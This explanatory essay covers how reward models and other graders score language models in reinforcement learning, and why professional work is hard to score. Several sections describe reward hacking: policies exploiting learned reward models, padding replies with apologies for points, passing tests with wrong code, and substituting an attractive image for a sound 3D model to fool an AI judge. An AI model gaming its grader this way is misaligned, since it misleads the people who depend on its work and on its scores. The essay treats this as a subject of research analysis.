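# Reliable reward models for real-world tasks, and whether they are harder to build than compute is to scale

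## What is a reward model, and what does it do in training?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by grading its attempts at a task and adjusting the system so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Companies that build large language models use it late in training, after a model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate answers that people wrote. The score is called the reward, and anything that assigns it is a grader, whether a program, a person or another AI model. A reward model is a grader that has learned, from examples of people's choices, to predict which response people would prefer. Its prediction serves as the reward.

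Training of this kind can teach a model only what the score captures. This hardly matters for arithmetic or a sorting function, because a program can check the result, but it is a serious restriction for a legal memo or a month of bookkeeping. Some people now think a reliable score for such work is harder to obtain than more computing power. Judging that claim requires understanding how a score changes a model and where scores come from when no program can supply them.

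### One step of training

Researchers call the model in training the policy because, mathematically, it is a rule that gives a probability to each possible response to a prompt. In each training step, the policy writes several responses to each prompt, the grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make the higher-scoring ones more probable. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a popular algorithm for this, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek later used for its R1 models. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes training the first of these, R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions and 16 responses to each, so the grader scored 512 responses.

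GRPO compares each response with the others in its group. It turns the reward into an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy makes four attempts at a problem and gets one right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right attempt an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the right attempt and lowers it for the wrong ones, with a cap on how far a single update can go. In the basic version, all tokens in a response share one advantage, so a correct answer reached through bad reasoning gets full credit. The older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network of similar size to estimate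 how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves a lot of memory.

The drawback is that a group of equal scores provides no training signal. If all four attempts are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* that if a policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of G attempts is uniform (all right or all wrong) with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With four attempts, that is one in eight when the policy succeeds half the time, and 81% when it succeeds one time in twenty. In a logged run on grade-school mathematics, 69% of 800 groups were uniform, most of them all wrong. Training with groups of four raised accuracy only from 25.5% to 28.4%, while groups of eight raised it to 81.7%. Larger groups require more computation, so some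 developers discard the uniform ones instead. For example, the recipe in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

A learned grader rarely produces exact ties, but the same formula exaggerates small differences between its scores. Scores of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.70 give the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0, because the formula divides by the standard deviation. If the 0.01 difference is noise, the policy trains on that noise. A grader therefore has to rank attempts by the same model at the same task, which requires finer distinctions than telling good work from bad in general.

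### Learning a score from comparisons

R1-Zero's training run produced more than five million responses. Paying people to read that many would be impractical, so developers collect a limited number of human judgements, usually comparisons, for work that a program cannot check and train a model to extrapolate from them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

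The classic case is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022). The researchers hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, so this is an efficient way to gather comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of the pairs, which is respectable for a subjective task but means that the data contain a good deal of disagreement before any model is trained on them.

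The reward model itself is a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. To connect that number to the comparisons, developers use a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the difference is 1.0 and the formula gives a 73% probability that the annotator prefers A. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of three gives 95%. Training minimises a loss, which for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. The loss in this example is 0.31 if the annotator preferred A and 1.31 if the annotator preferred B. In the second case, the update moves the scores towards the opposite order. Over tens of thousands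 of pairs, the scores come to match the annotators' choices as closely as the model can fit them.

Lambert explains in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of an online textbook, that only the difference between two scores matters: scores of 12.0 and 11.0 also give 73%. A score on its own therefore can't show that a response is, for example, good enough to send to a client. The comparison also leaves out the annotator's reasons. Liu and colleagues give a real example in which someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check recent sources. The annotator preferred the second answer, perhaps because the name was correct, because the answer was cautious, or just because it was fuller. The label is the same in each case, so the reward model has to infer what people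 value from many such labels.

Sometimes another AI compares the responses instead of people. For R1's helpfulness reward model, *DeepSeek-R1* used an earlier DeepSeek model to compare each pair of responses four times, with the order shuffled, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. It also matched the lengths of winning and losing responses across the dataset to limit any bias towards long answers.

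### The objective, and best-of-n

A reward model has learned from certain kinds of response, and its scores deserve least trust on text unlike any of them. Unrestrained training tends to go there. The standard precaution is to charge the policy for moving away from where it started:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

In this expression, x is a prompt, y is the policy's response, π(y | x) is the probability the policy gives that response, and π_ref is the reference policy, normally the model before reinforcement learning. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence (Kullback-Leibler divergence), which measures in nats how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. If training has made a response ten times as probable, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the response loses 0.23 points of reward. The response is worth reinforcing only if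 the grader's score is high enough to offset this penalty.

Developers choose very different values of β. Shao and colleagues, who trained against a learned reward model, used 0.04. R1-Zero used programs as graders, set β to 0.001, and updated the reference point to the current policy every 400 steps. *Reasoning Curriculum* drops the penalty to encourage exploration. Drifting far from the starting policy is less risky when a program checks the answers. The penalty is also the same for a real improvement as for an equally large move towards a trick that fools the grader.

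Reward models also have uses outside training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mentions filtering data and choosing among responses when a model is in use. The simplest way to choose is best-of-n, which draws n responses to the prompt, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's parameters. Researchers like best-of-n as an experimental tool because they can vary the reward model's influence by changing n. The reward model has no influence at n = 1, but at n = 1,000 it picks the highest-scoring of a thousand responses, which may be excellent or badly overrated.

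### Four kinds of grader

A program can grade a function that converts dates from one format to another by running it on test cases and checking whether the outputs match the expected ones. A script can also grade math answers by comparing them with the key, if the policy puts its final answer in a fixed place. A reward from such a check is called a verifiable reward. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report on a Chinese model, describes rule-based rewards as precise and interpretable but limited to what deterministic rules can express.

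No such rule exists for a reply to an annoyed customer. A Bradley-Terry reward model scores the reply with a single number and gives no explanation.

An AI judge is a language model that assesses another model's output, often after writing out its reasoning. For example, it might compare two summaries of the same meeting. Lambert reproduces a well-known judge prompt that asks for a short explanation and then a verdict of A, B or tie. The prompt also tells the judge to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, which suggests its designers expected these to bias the verdict. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) turns verdicts into rewards by having a judge compare each response with a fixed reference response, and builds a length penalty into the result. *GLM-5* reports that generative graders like these are harder to exploit, but that their scores vary more.

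A reward can also come from a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for one task. For a letter asking a landlord to return a deposit, the criteria might be that it states the amount, gives the date the tenancy ended, sets a deadline and makes no threats. An AI judge usually marks each criterion, and a formula combines the marks into one reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational testing, where examiners wanted different markers to reach the same grade. Marking each criterion separately makes the judgement easier to inspect, but, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes, the reward still depends heavily on whatever does the marking.

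In practice the categories overlap, because a reward called "verifiable" can still depend on a learned grader. The *Step 3.5 Flash* developers use AI models to check answers even in science and mathematics, because this beat a standard answer-matching program by an average of 2.0% in their tests.

### Proxy and true reward

All of these graders supply a proxy reward, a number that stands in for the true reward, which is the quality that people want but cannot measure directly. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. Goodhart's law is usually quoted in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The same thing can happen when a policy is trained on a proxy reward. Suppose annotators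 tend to prefer customer replies that apologise. In replies that people wrote, apologies may well go with care and competence, so a reward model that gives points for them will be accurate on those replies. But a policy in training can collect the points by apologising more, without otherwise improving its replies, and this breaks the correlation that the reward model relied on. Test suites have the same weakness, because code can pass the tests and still be wrong on inputs that the tests leave out.

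### From preferences to programs and back

In 2022, the standard way to apply reinforcement learning to a language model was the InstructGPT recipe, which used human comparisons and a scalar reward model. Training on verifiable rewards emerged in 2024. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) credits Lambert and colleagues with formalizing it, and says that such rewards need few resources, are easy to interpret and are harder to exploit. The R1-Zero results supported this approach in early 2025. The model's reward checked only whether the answer was correct and whether the output followed the required format, and its accuracy on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The *DeepSeek-R1* team kept learned reward models out of the reasoning tasks because it had found that policies exploit them in long training runs.

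Even DeepSeek never made the switch completely. R1-Zero was weak at writing and open-ended questions, and its answers were hard to read. For the finished R1, DeepSeek brought back reward models for general tasks, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training against them risked reward hacking, or earning a high reward without doing the task as intended. Over that final stage, the score on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended responses, rose from 75.6 to 92.3, while the AIME score hardly changed. The ArenaHard gain is probably partly real. But ArenaHard uses an AI judge, and the helpfulness reward model was trained on comparisons made by an AI judge using ArenaHard's prompt format, so some of the gain may reflect a better fit to that style of judging.

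The DeepSeek team concluded that progress needs hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, and that tasks such as writing lack the verifier. Developers have since tried using rubrics and AI judges to fill that gap. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes the model two generations later, still uses programs for tasks that are easy to verify but drops scalar reward models entirely. On harder tasks, the policy itself judges answers with the help of rubrics, and it is trained to judge alongside everything else it learns. The paper reports that this needs only a small set of human annotations and calls the scoring highly robust. But because the same network produces and judges the answers, a gap in its knowledge that causes an error can also keep it from noticing the error.

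## Why is good work in a real job so hard to score?

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) extends the DeepSeek team's point about writing to tasks in general. Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. Wei calls this verifier's law, and expects AI to solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify.

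Wei lists five conditions that make training easy: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking a solution takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of the check closely follows the quality of the solution, and solutions can easily be ranked from worse to better instead of only sorted into right and wrong. A sudoku meets the first four. It may take an hour to solve, but a program can check a completed grid instantly, and nobody disputes what counts as correct.

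As evidence, Wei points out that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions, and that AI has solved most benchmarks so far. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, as Wei also says, benchmarks that fail these conditions struggle to become popular. That leaves few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison. Wei's explanation of the mechanism is more persuasive. A fast and accurate check lets a developer run many training steps and learn a lot from each.

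### Scoring a market-entry memo

Suppose a Danish maker of cargo bikes asks a consultant whether to start selling in Spain. The consultant spends a week on a six-page memo with a spreadsheet and a recommendation.

The memo only partly meets the condition of objective truth, because two experienced readers would agree that it should give the correct tax rate but might not agree that a trial in Barcelona is wiser than a national launch. Checking it takes hours, because a careful reader has to open the sources and rework the spreadsheet. Few people know the Spanish market well enough to do this, so the checking doesn't scale. Readers' judgments are also noisy, because they may favor a memo with attractive charts. Ranking memos is easy when one is good and another is terrible, but reinforcement learning compares several attempts by the same model, and these may differ mainly in whether they assume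 that 4% or 6% of households will buy a bike.

A developer could still write a program to score the memo. It might give a point for each of these checks:

| Check | A bad memo that passes |
|---|---|
| Has all the required headings and 1,500 to 3,000 words | Fills the sections with general facts about Spain |
| Every link opens | Cites real pages that don't support its claims |
| The spreadsheet's totals add up | Adds correctly, but counts ordinary bicycles as part of the market |
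| Names at least three competitors | Names three firms that sell only children's bikes |
| Ends with a clear recommendation | Recommends opening ten shops, which the client can't afford |

One memo could have all five faults and still get full marks. As a partial remedy, Wei suggests doing some of the checking in advance, as with an answer key or a set of test cases. For the memo, an expert could work out the market size and the relevant taxes beforehand, and the program could compare the memo's figures with these. That would catch the third fault. But the expert has to do this again for every new memo, the figures go out of date, and no answer key covers a strategy the expert didn't think of.

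### What the program can't see

Clients leave much of what they expect out of their requests. The bike company won't think to write that bad news belongs on the first page, or that its directors distrust forecasts without a range. Professionals learn such standards on the job and often notice them only when work falls short. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem when they built the *Remote Labor Index*, a test of AI agents on freelance projects. In early trials they used a detailed rubric for each project, but found that work could satisfy the rubric and still fail professional standards, particularly in design.

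Other requirements depend on facts that only the client knows. Perhaps the company nearly went bankrupt after opening shops in Germany, and its bank now forbids long leases. A grader without this information may give full marks to a plan for ten Spanish shops. Missing context hurts the policy too. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested this in *GDPval*, using a benchmark that OpenAI built from professional work. When they cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files, GPT-5 did worse. The standard version puts all the context in the prompt and excludes work that relies heavily on tacit knowledge or on communication between people.

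The company's profits in Spain are the most relevant evidence about the memo, but they arrive years after the consultant hands it in. They are also a single result that depends partly on luck, since a sound plan can fail because a rival cuts its prices. Wei gives the example of a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which takes years to test. Mazeika and colleagues left search-engine optimisation out of their benchmark because evaluators would have had to wait to judge it.

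Graders who don't know the outcome have to judge the reasoning, and more than one conclusion may be reasonable. One excellent memo might recommend working through a Spanish distributor, and another waiting a year. A program that compares every memo with one model answer would mark at least one of them wrong. Human experts can see the merits of both, but they may disagree about which is better, because one cares more about growth and another about avoiding losses. Asking more experts gives a steadier average, but it may still differ from what this client would choose.

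Mistakes are also easier to make than to find. A policy can write in a second that Madrid refunds 30% of the price of a cargo bike. A grader has to look up the city's rules, check that the scheme is still open and find out who qualifies. Wei quotes Brandolini's law, the internet adage that refuting nonsense takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. The grader has to do this work for true claims too, because it can't tell which claims are false without checking them.

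### How two benchmarks graded paid work

Patwardhan and colleagues dealt with these problems mainly by paying experts. They selected 44 mostly digital occupations with high total wages from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a price quote for medical equipment. For a subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, which they ranked. The headline score is how often experts rated a model's work as good as or better than a professional's. The blinding wasn't perfect, because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name and OpenAI's models often used em dashes.

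For the GDPval benchmark, experts took 109 minutes on average to assess a piece of work that takes a professional 404 minutes to produce. At median US wages, the assessment costs $86 and the work costs $361. That is affordable for a benchmark but too expensive for training. At that rate, experts would need about 930 hours to grade the 512 responses in each step of DeepSeek's R1-Zero run, and grading all 10,400 steps would cost about $458 million.

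The experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, about as often as the contractors who ranked responses for InstructGPT. OpenAI also trained an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Suppose there are no ties, and each expert independently sides with the majority of the profession with the same probability on every pair. Agreement of 71% then requires a probability of about 82%, because 0.824² + 0.176² = 0.71. The automated grader would side with the majority about 75% of the time, and a majority vote of three experts would do so about 92% of the time. These figures are rough because real pairs vary in difficulty, but they suggest that the grader makes noticeably more errors than the five-point gap in agreement implies. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

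A comparison also doesn't show how bad the losing work is. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review GPT-5's losses, the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and about 3% were "catastrophic", a category that includes wrong diagnoses and recommendations of fraud. In another 23%, the experts preferred the model's work to the human's. A reward based only on wins and losses would score a slightly dull report the same as a dangerous one if both lost.

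The Remote Labor Index uses 240 projects, most of them work that freelancers had already sold to clients, including animations, floor plans and data analysis. The projects took professionals a mean of 28.9 hours. After finding rubrics inadequate, Mazeika and colleagues asked evaluators to compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Three evaluators judged each project independently, and the majority decided. Each evaluation took only 11.4 minutes on average, partly because the benchmark favours work that people can inspect on a screen, and partly because many failures were obvious. About 18% of the AI deliverables had corrupted files, and some videos lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

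The evaluators agreed on 94.4% of these decisions, compared with 71% in GDPval, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every project fails. The best agent at the time completed only 2.5% of the projects, and two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% would agree 95% of the time. Evaluators' agreement when comparing two AI deliverables is a better guide, and that task is closer to what a grader has to do in training. Evaluators could choose either deliverable or a tie. They agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance, though they picked opposite winners only 5.9% of the time.

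Scores on both benchmarks have risen quickly. On GDPval, the best model in the original paper, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, and they considered GDPval close to saturation. On the Remote Labor Index, the top score was 2.5% in October 2025 and rose to 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, in less than a year. In November, *Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) listed 41.3% for Anthropic's newest model and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

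These results partly support verifier's law. OpenAI (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scores 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and a program can check most answers of that kind. The same model completes about a fifth of the freelance projects, but these also require skills with images, sound and design software that mathematics doesn't, so verification may explain only part of the gap. Anthropic's score more than doubled between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, so work that is hard to score can still improve fast.

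Brand and Burnham, writing for the research group Epoch AI, doubt that high scores would mean AI can do whole jobs, because the tasks come with clear instructions and no wider business context. They add that little is known about whether the judges think like paying customers or respond to superficial features. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch has since graded models on its own work, where it knows the context, and that none met its standard for employees.

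The Center for AI Safety (2026), in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, tried to replace the human evaluators of the Remote Labor Index with an AI agent. The agent opened the files in real applications, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the work. The researchers adjusted its threshold so that it accepted about 3% of work by four older models, in line with the human verdicts. They then ran it on two newer models:

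| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so it could track progress. But it couldn't measure how much of the work was good enough to sell. One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. A grader has to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry to catch this, and current agents are weak at operating such software. If this judge's scores had been used as the reward for training, they could have reinforced submitting a generated picture in place of a sound 3D model.

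### Paying for the part that can be measured

Economists studied a version of this problem long before anyone trained language models. *What Info Is Verifiable?*, an essay on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, explains their distinction between verifiable and unverifiable information. People can insure themselves against rain but not against feeling discouraged, because a court can establish whether it rained but not how they felt. Similarly, it is much easier to write a contract that pays a consultant for delivering a memo by Friday than one that pays for good judgement.

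It may seem best to pay for whatever is verifiable and hope for the rest. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) why this can backfire. In their model, an employer can't observe a worker's effort directly and pays a bonus on a noisy measure of it. The worker divides effort among several tasks, and would do some of each even on a fixed salary. If there are two tasks and the employer can measure only the first, the best bonus rate is:

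bonus = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂ / C₂₂) / (1 + r · σ² · (C₁₁ − C₁₂² / C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it. C₁₂ describes how much more burdensome one task becomes as the worker does more of the other. The worker's dislike of risk is r, and the noise in the measure is σ². Both lower the best bonus, because a worker whose pay depends on luck wants compensation for it.

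If we ignore risk, the bottom of the fraction is 1. With B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ also set to 1, the best bonus depends only on how much the tasks compete. If they don't compete at all, C₁₂ is zero and the best bonus is 1, which pays the worker the full value of the measured task. If C₁₂ is 0.5, the best bonus drops to 0.5. If the unmeasured task is also twice as valuable as the measured one, the best bonus is zero, and the employer should pay only a salary. Holmström and Milgrom used the example of teachers, who may neglect curiosity and creative thinking if schools pay them for pupils' test scores, because the tests don't measure those things.

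In the cargo-bike memo, correct sums and working links are the measurable task, and business judgement is the one that is hard to measure. A policy has a limited number of tokens to use on each response, though it doesn't get tired as a worker does. All its skills also share the same parameters, so improving one can damage another. The habits it learned by imitating human work roughly correspond to what a worker does on a fixed salary. A strong KL penalty helps preserve those habits, much as keeping a bonus small helps preserve the worker's.

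The comparison doesn't always favour weak incentives. The part of the formula about risk has no obvious equivalent for a policy, which needs no compensation for an uncertain reward. Some skills also support each other. For instance, training on checkable mathematics might improve the reasoning in a memo. In such cases C₁₂ is negative, and at −0.5 the best bonus in the example rises to 1.5. Whether rewarding the checkable part of a job helps or harms the rest is an empirical question, and the answer may vary by job.

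*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, draws on another part of economics, the study of incomplete contracts. A contract is incomplete if it doesn't specify what the parties should do in every situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because people can't foresee everything, writing more clauses costs money, and courts can't verify some of what matters. The paper argues that reward functions are incomplete for similar reasons. In its example, a robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase is in the way and the reward doesn't account for vases, the robot will knock it over. A human worker with an equally incomplete contract would walk around the vase, because law, custom and common sense fill in what the contract leaves out.

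On this view, adding more rules to the reward will never be enough, and an AI system also needs some way to learn the unwritten ones. Language models have partly provided this since 2018. They are trained on a great deal of text about how people behave at work, so a policy may avoid the vase without a specific reward for doing so, and an AI judge may penalize a broken one without a specific rule. But neither can infer from this general knowledge that this client's bank forbids long leases.

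### Is checking easier than doing?

Many proposals for supervising AI assume that judging work is easier than producing it. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, alignment researcher Jan Leike gives the example of a model that writes an entire code base. People are bad at finding all the bugs in that much code. But if a second model points out a possible bug, a person can check whether it is real much more easily than they could have found it.

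John Wentworth, in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, argues that checking a solution is not always easier than producing one. Wentworth traces the belief that checking is easier to NP, a class of problems defined, roughly, by having solutions that are easy to verify. Wentworth's counterexample is the question of whether a computer program eventually stops or runs forever. Writing a program that stops is trivial, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it stops.

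A commenter on the post replied that this makes verification look harder than it needs to be. If a customer asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall, a foot-tall pile is easy to check. If the pile barely exceeds six inches, the customer can ask for more sand instead of finding a better ruler. Likewise, someone who wants a program that stops can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop. A grader could apply the same rule to the memo and refuse to reward claims that it can't check. This would train the policy to write memos that are easy to check, though it might also discourage good ideas that are hard to prove.

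The defence of Wentworth's position in the discussion is that a checker has to cope with everything it might receive, including work designed to fool it, and that this is a bigger difficulty than borderline cases. Rejecting unclear work doesn't help if bad work looks clear. On this account, reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every error, and fraud is easier to catch than to commit only if most of it can go unnoticed. People also tend to outsource work that is easy to check, so everyday experience makes checking seem easier than it is. The commenter answered that a meaningful chance of catching a fault is enough to make delegation useful, and that writers don't catch every error either.

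In reinforcement learning, the harm from an imperfect grader depends on what it misses. A reviewer who catches 80% of frauds may deter a person who fears losing their career. A policy faces no such penalty unless the reward includes one, and it makes many attempts. If one type of error regularly escapes the grader and raises the score, training will make that error more common, even without any intent to deceive. Occasional random misses do much less harm because they don't push training in a consistent direction.

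Other replies to Wentworth concerned what the producer supplies along with the work. A semiprime is the product of two primes. Anyone can make a large one by multiplying two primes, but checking that a given number is semiprime may require factoring it, which is very hard. If the producer also supplies the two primes, the check becomes easy. A memo can similarly come with supporting material, such as quotations from its sources and a spreadsheet with visible formulas. This material makes the memo's contents easier to check, but it doesn't show what the memo leaves out, such as a competitor that is about to enter the market.

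The same limit applies to Leike's approach. The commenter who disagreed with Wentworth accepted that telling whether software has a security hole is extremely hard, but argued that confirming a hole is usually easy once somebody has found it. In entries from a contest for writing deceptive code, the commenter had found that lay people could recognise the tricks fairly quickly after someone pointed them out. Another participant objected that confirming individual problems never establishes that none remain. A developer can fix everything the critic finds and still not know whether the code is safe.

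In both benchmarks of paid work, doing a task took people longer on average than checking it, almost four times as long in GDPval and about 150 times as long in the Remote Labor Index. But GDPval's experts still disagreed in 29% of cases after checking the work. In tests by the Center for AI Safety, a separate AI agent reviewed each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the critic was satisfied or the budget ran out. This improved the results, even though an AI judge accepted more than twice as much of the finished work as people did. A critic is useful if it finds one real fault, but a judge has to notice every serious fault to decide whether to accept the work.

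## How accurate are learned reward models, and does the accuracy carry over?

A reward model's accuracy is the share of comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the response labeled better. With two responses, random guessing gives 50% accuracy. The highest possible accuracy depends on who supplied the labels, because people disagree and no reward model can match all of them.

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of pairs, so a reward model as good as a typical contractor would match another contractor's choices about 73% of the time. A model that always picked the majority's choice would match an individual's label about 84% of the time, by the same calculation as for GDPval's experts. A score of 95% on such data would suggest that the test pairs had leaked into the model's training data.

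Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), using 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. With ties excluded, the best reward model matched 66.6% of the votes, and a panel of AI judges matched 68.6%. Each pair of answers had only one vote, so it's hard to tell how much of the reward model's disagreement with voters came from its errors and how much from differences in visitors' tastes.

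### RewardBench 2

In their benchmark, RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues mostly avoided the problem of taste by choosing questions on which a response can be right or wrong. It has 1,865 prompts. In five of its six domains, each prompt comes with one right response and three wrong ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. About 70% of the prompts are unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots, so a reward model is less likely to have already trained on them.

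| Domain | Prompts | What should score highest | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | The answer without subtle errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | The answer that obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 |
| Math | 183 | The correct solution | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | A suitable refusal of a harmful request | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | The answer to the question asked, not to a similar one | 98.4 |
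| Ties | 102 | Any right answer, when there are several | 81.2 |

The last domain uses questions like "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong is wider than the spread among the right answers. The spread matters in training because if "red" regularly scored well above "green", the policy would learn to say "red" every time.

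The table shows the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model with eight billion parameters. Its average of 84.1 is the highest that Malik and colleagues published. It still ranked first when Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) wrote *One Bias After Another*, and the top five models were within about five points of one another. Among general-purpose models used as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 79.5. It beat the Skywork model by 12 points in math but trailed it by 18 in focus. The judges in the published ranking date from 2025, so newer ones may well score higher.

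Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, which offered two responses per prompt. Part of the drop comes from the new format, which pits one right response against three wrong ones. A reward model that ranks a right response above a wrong one 90% of the time would beat all three only 73% of the time if its errors were independent. The errors probably aren't independent, because a right response with an odd layout may lose to all three, so the format likely lowers scores by less than this calculation suggests.

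Reward models' clearest weakness is judging whether a response follows precise instructions. Of the 21 models in the published ranking, 14 score below 50% on this task. That hardly matters for a rule about the letter "u", because a program can check it, which is how Malik and colleagues labelled these examples. But a client may also ask for a memo that uses only figures from an attached file, or that avoids criticising a supplier. No simple program can check those instructions, and the benchmark doesn't show whether reward models judge them any better.

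### Choosing a response and training on it

Malik and colleagues then tested whether a high benchmark score predicts good results in use. For best-of-n, they had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on seven tests that included mathematics, programming and factual questions. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. They used a fairly weak model to generate the responses because stronger ones got so many of the 16 right that the choice made little difference.

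Training gave a less tidy result. The researchers used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO, the older reinforcement learning algorithm. Before training, it averaged 54.1 over nine tests. These five cases show the pattern:

| Model the reward model was built from | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-n result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, with reversed preference labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
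| Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

(The last two columns average different sets of tests, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.)

A terrible reward model ruined the policy. But nine Tulu-based reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.7 all produced policies that scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Of the 17 reward models, the one with the highest benchmark score also did best in best-of-n sampling, yet it barely improved the policy in training.

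That reward model started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy came from the Tulu series. Both descend from the same Meta base model and differ only in their later training. All three Llama-based reward models did poorly, and relaxing the KL penalty didn't close the gap. A mismatch in training prompts also hurt, but less. Two Tulu-based reward models trained only on the Skywork preference data, without prompts like those in the PPO run, produced policies that averaged 57.0 and 58.5.

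The best-of-n result makes this more puzzling, because the Llama-based reward model could evidently rank the Tulu model's responses. The problem must come from something that training adds. One possible cause is that the policy starts to write unfamiliar responses as it changes. Another is the size of the gaps between scores, which doesn't affect best-of-n. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the method behind a high-scoring reward model to one's own policy, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

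Frick and colleagues found an even worse relationship for the original RewardBench. They took nine reward models, mostly popular ones that did well on it, and had each pick a better and a worse response from 16 candidates for each of 8,000 prompts. They then trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each reward model's pairs, using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs directly and doesn't score new attempts during training. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the trained copies over six days. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce copies that visitors rated lower. Four of the nine copies rated slightly below the original Llama model, though within the margin of error.

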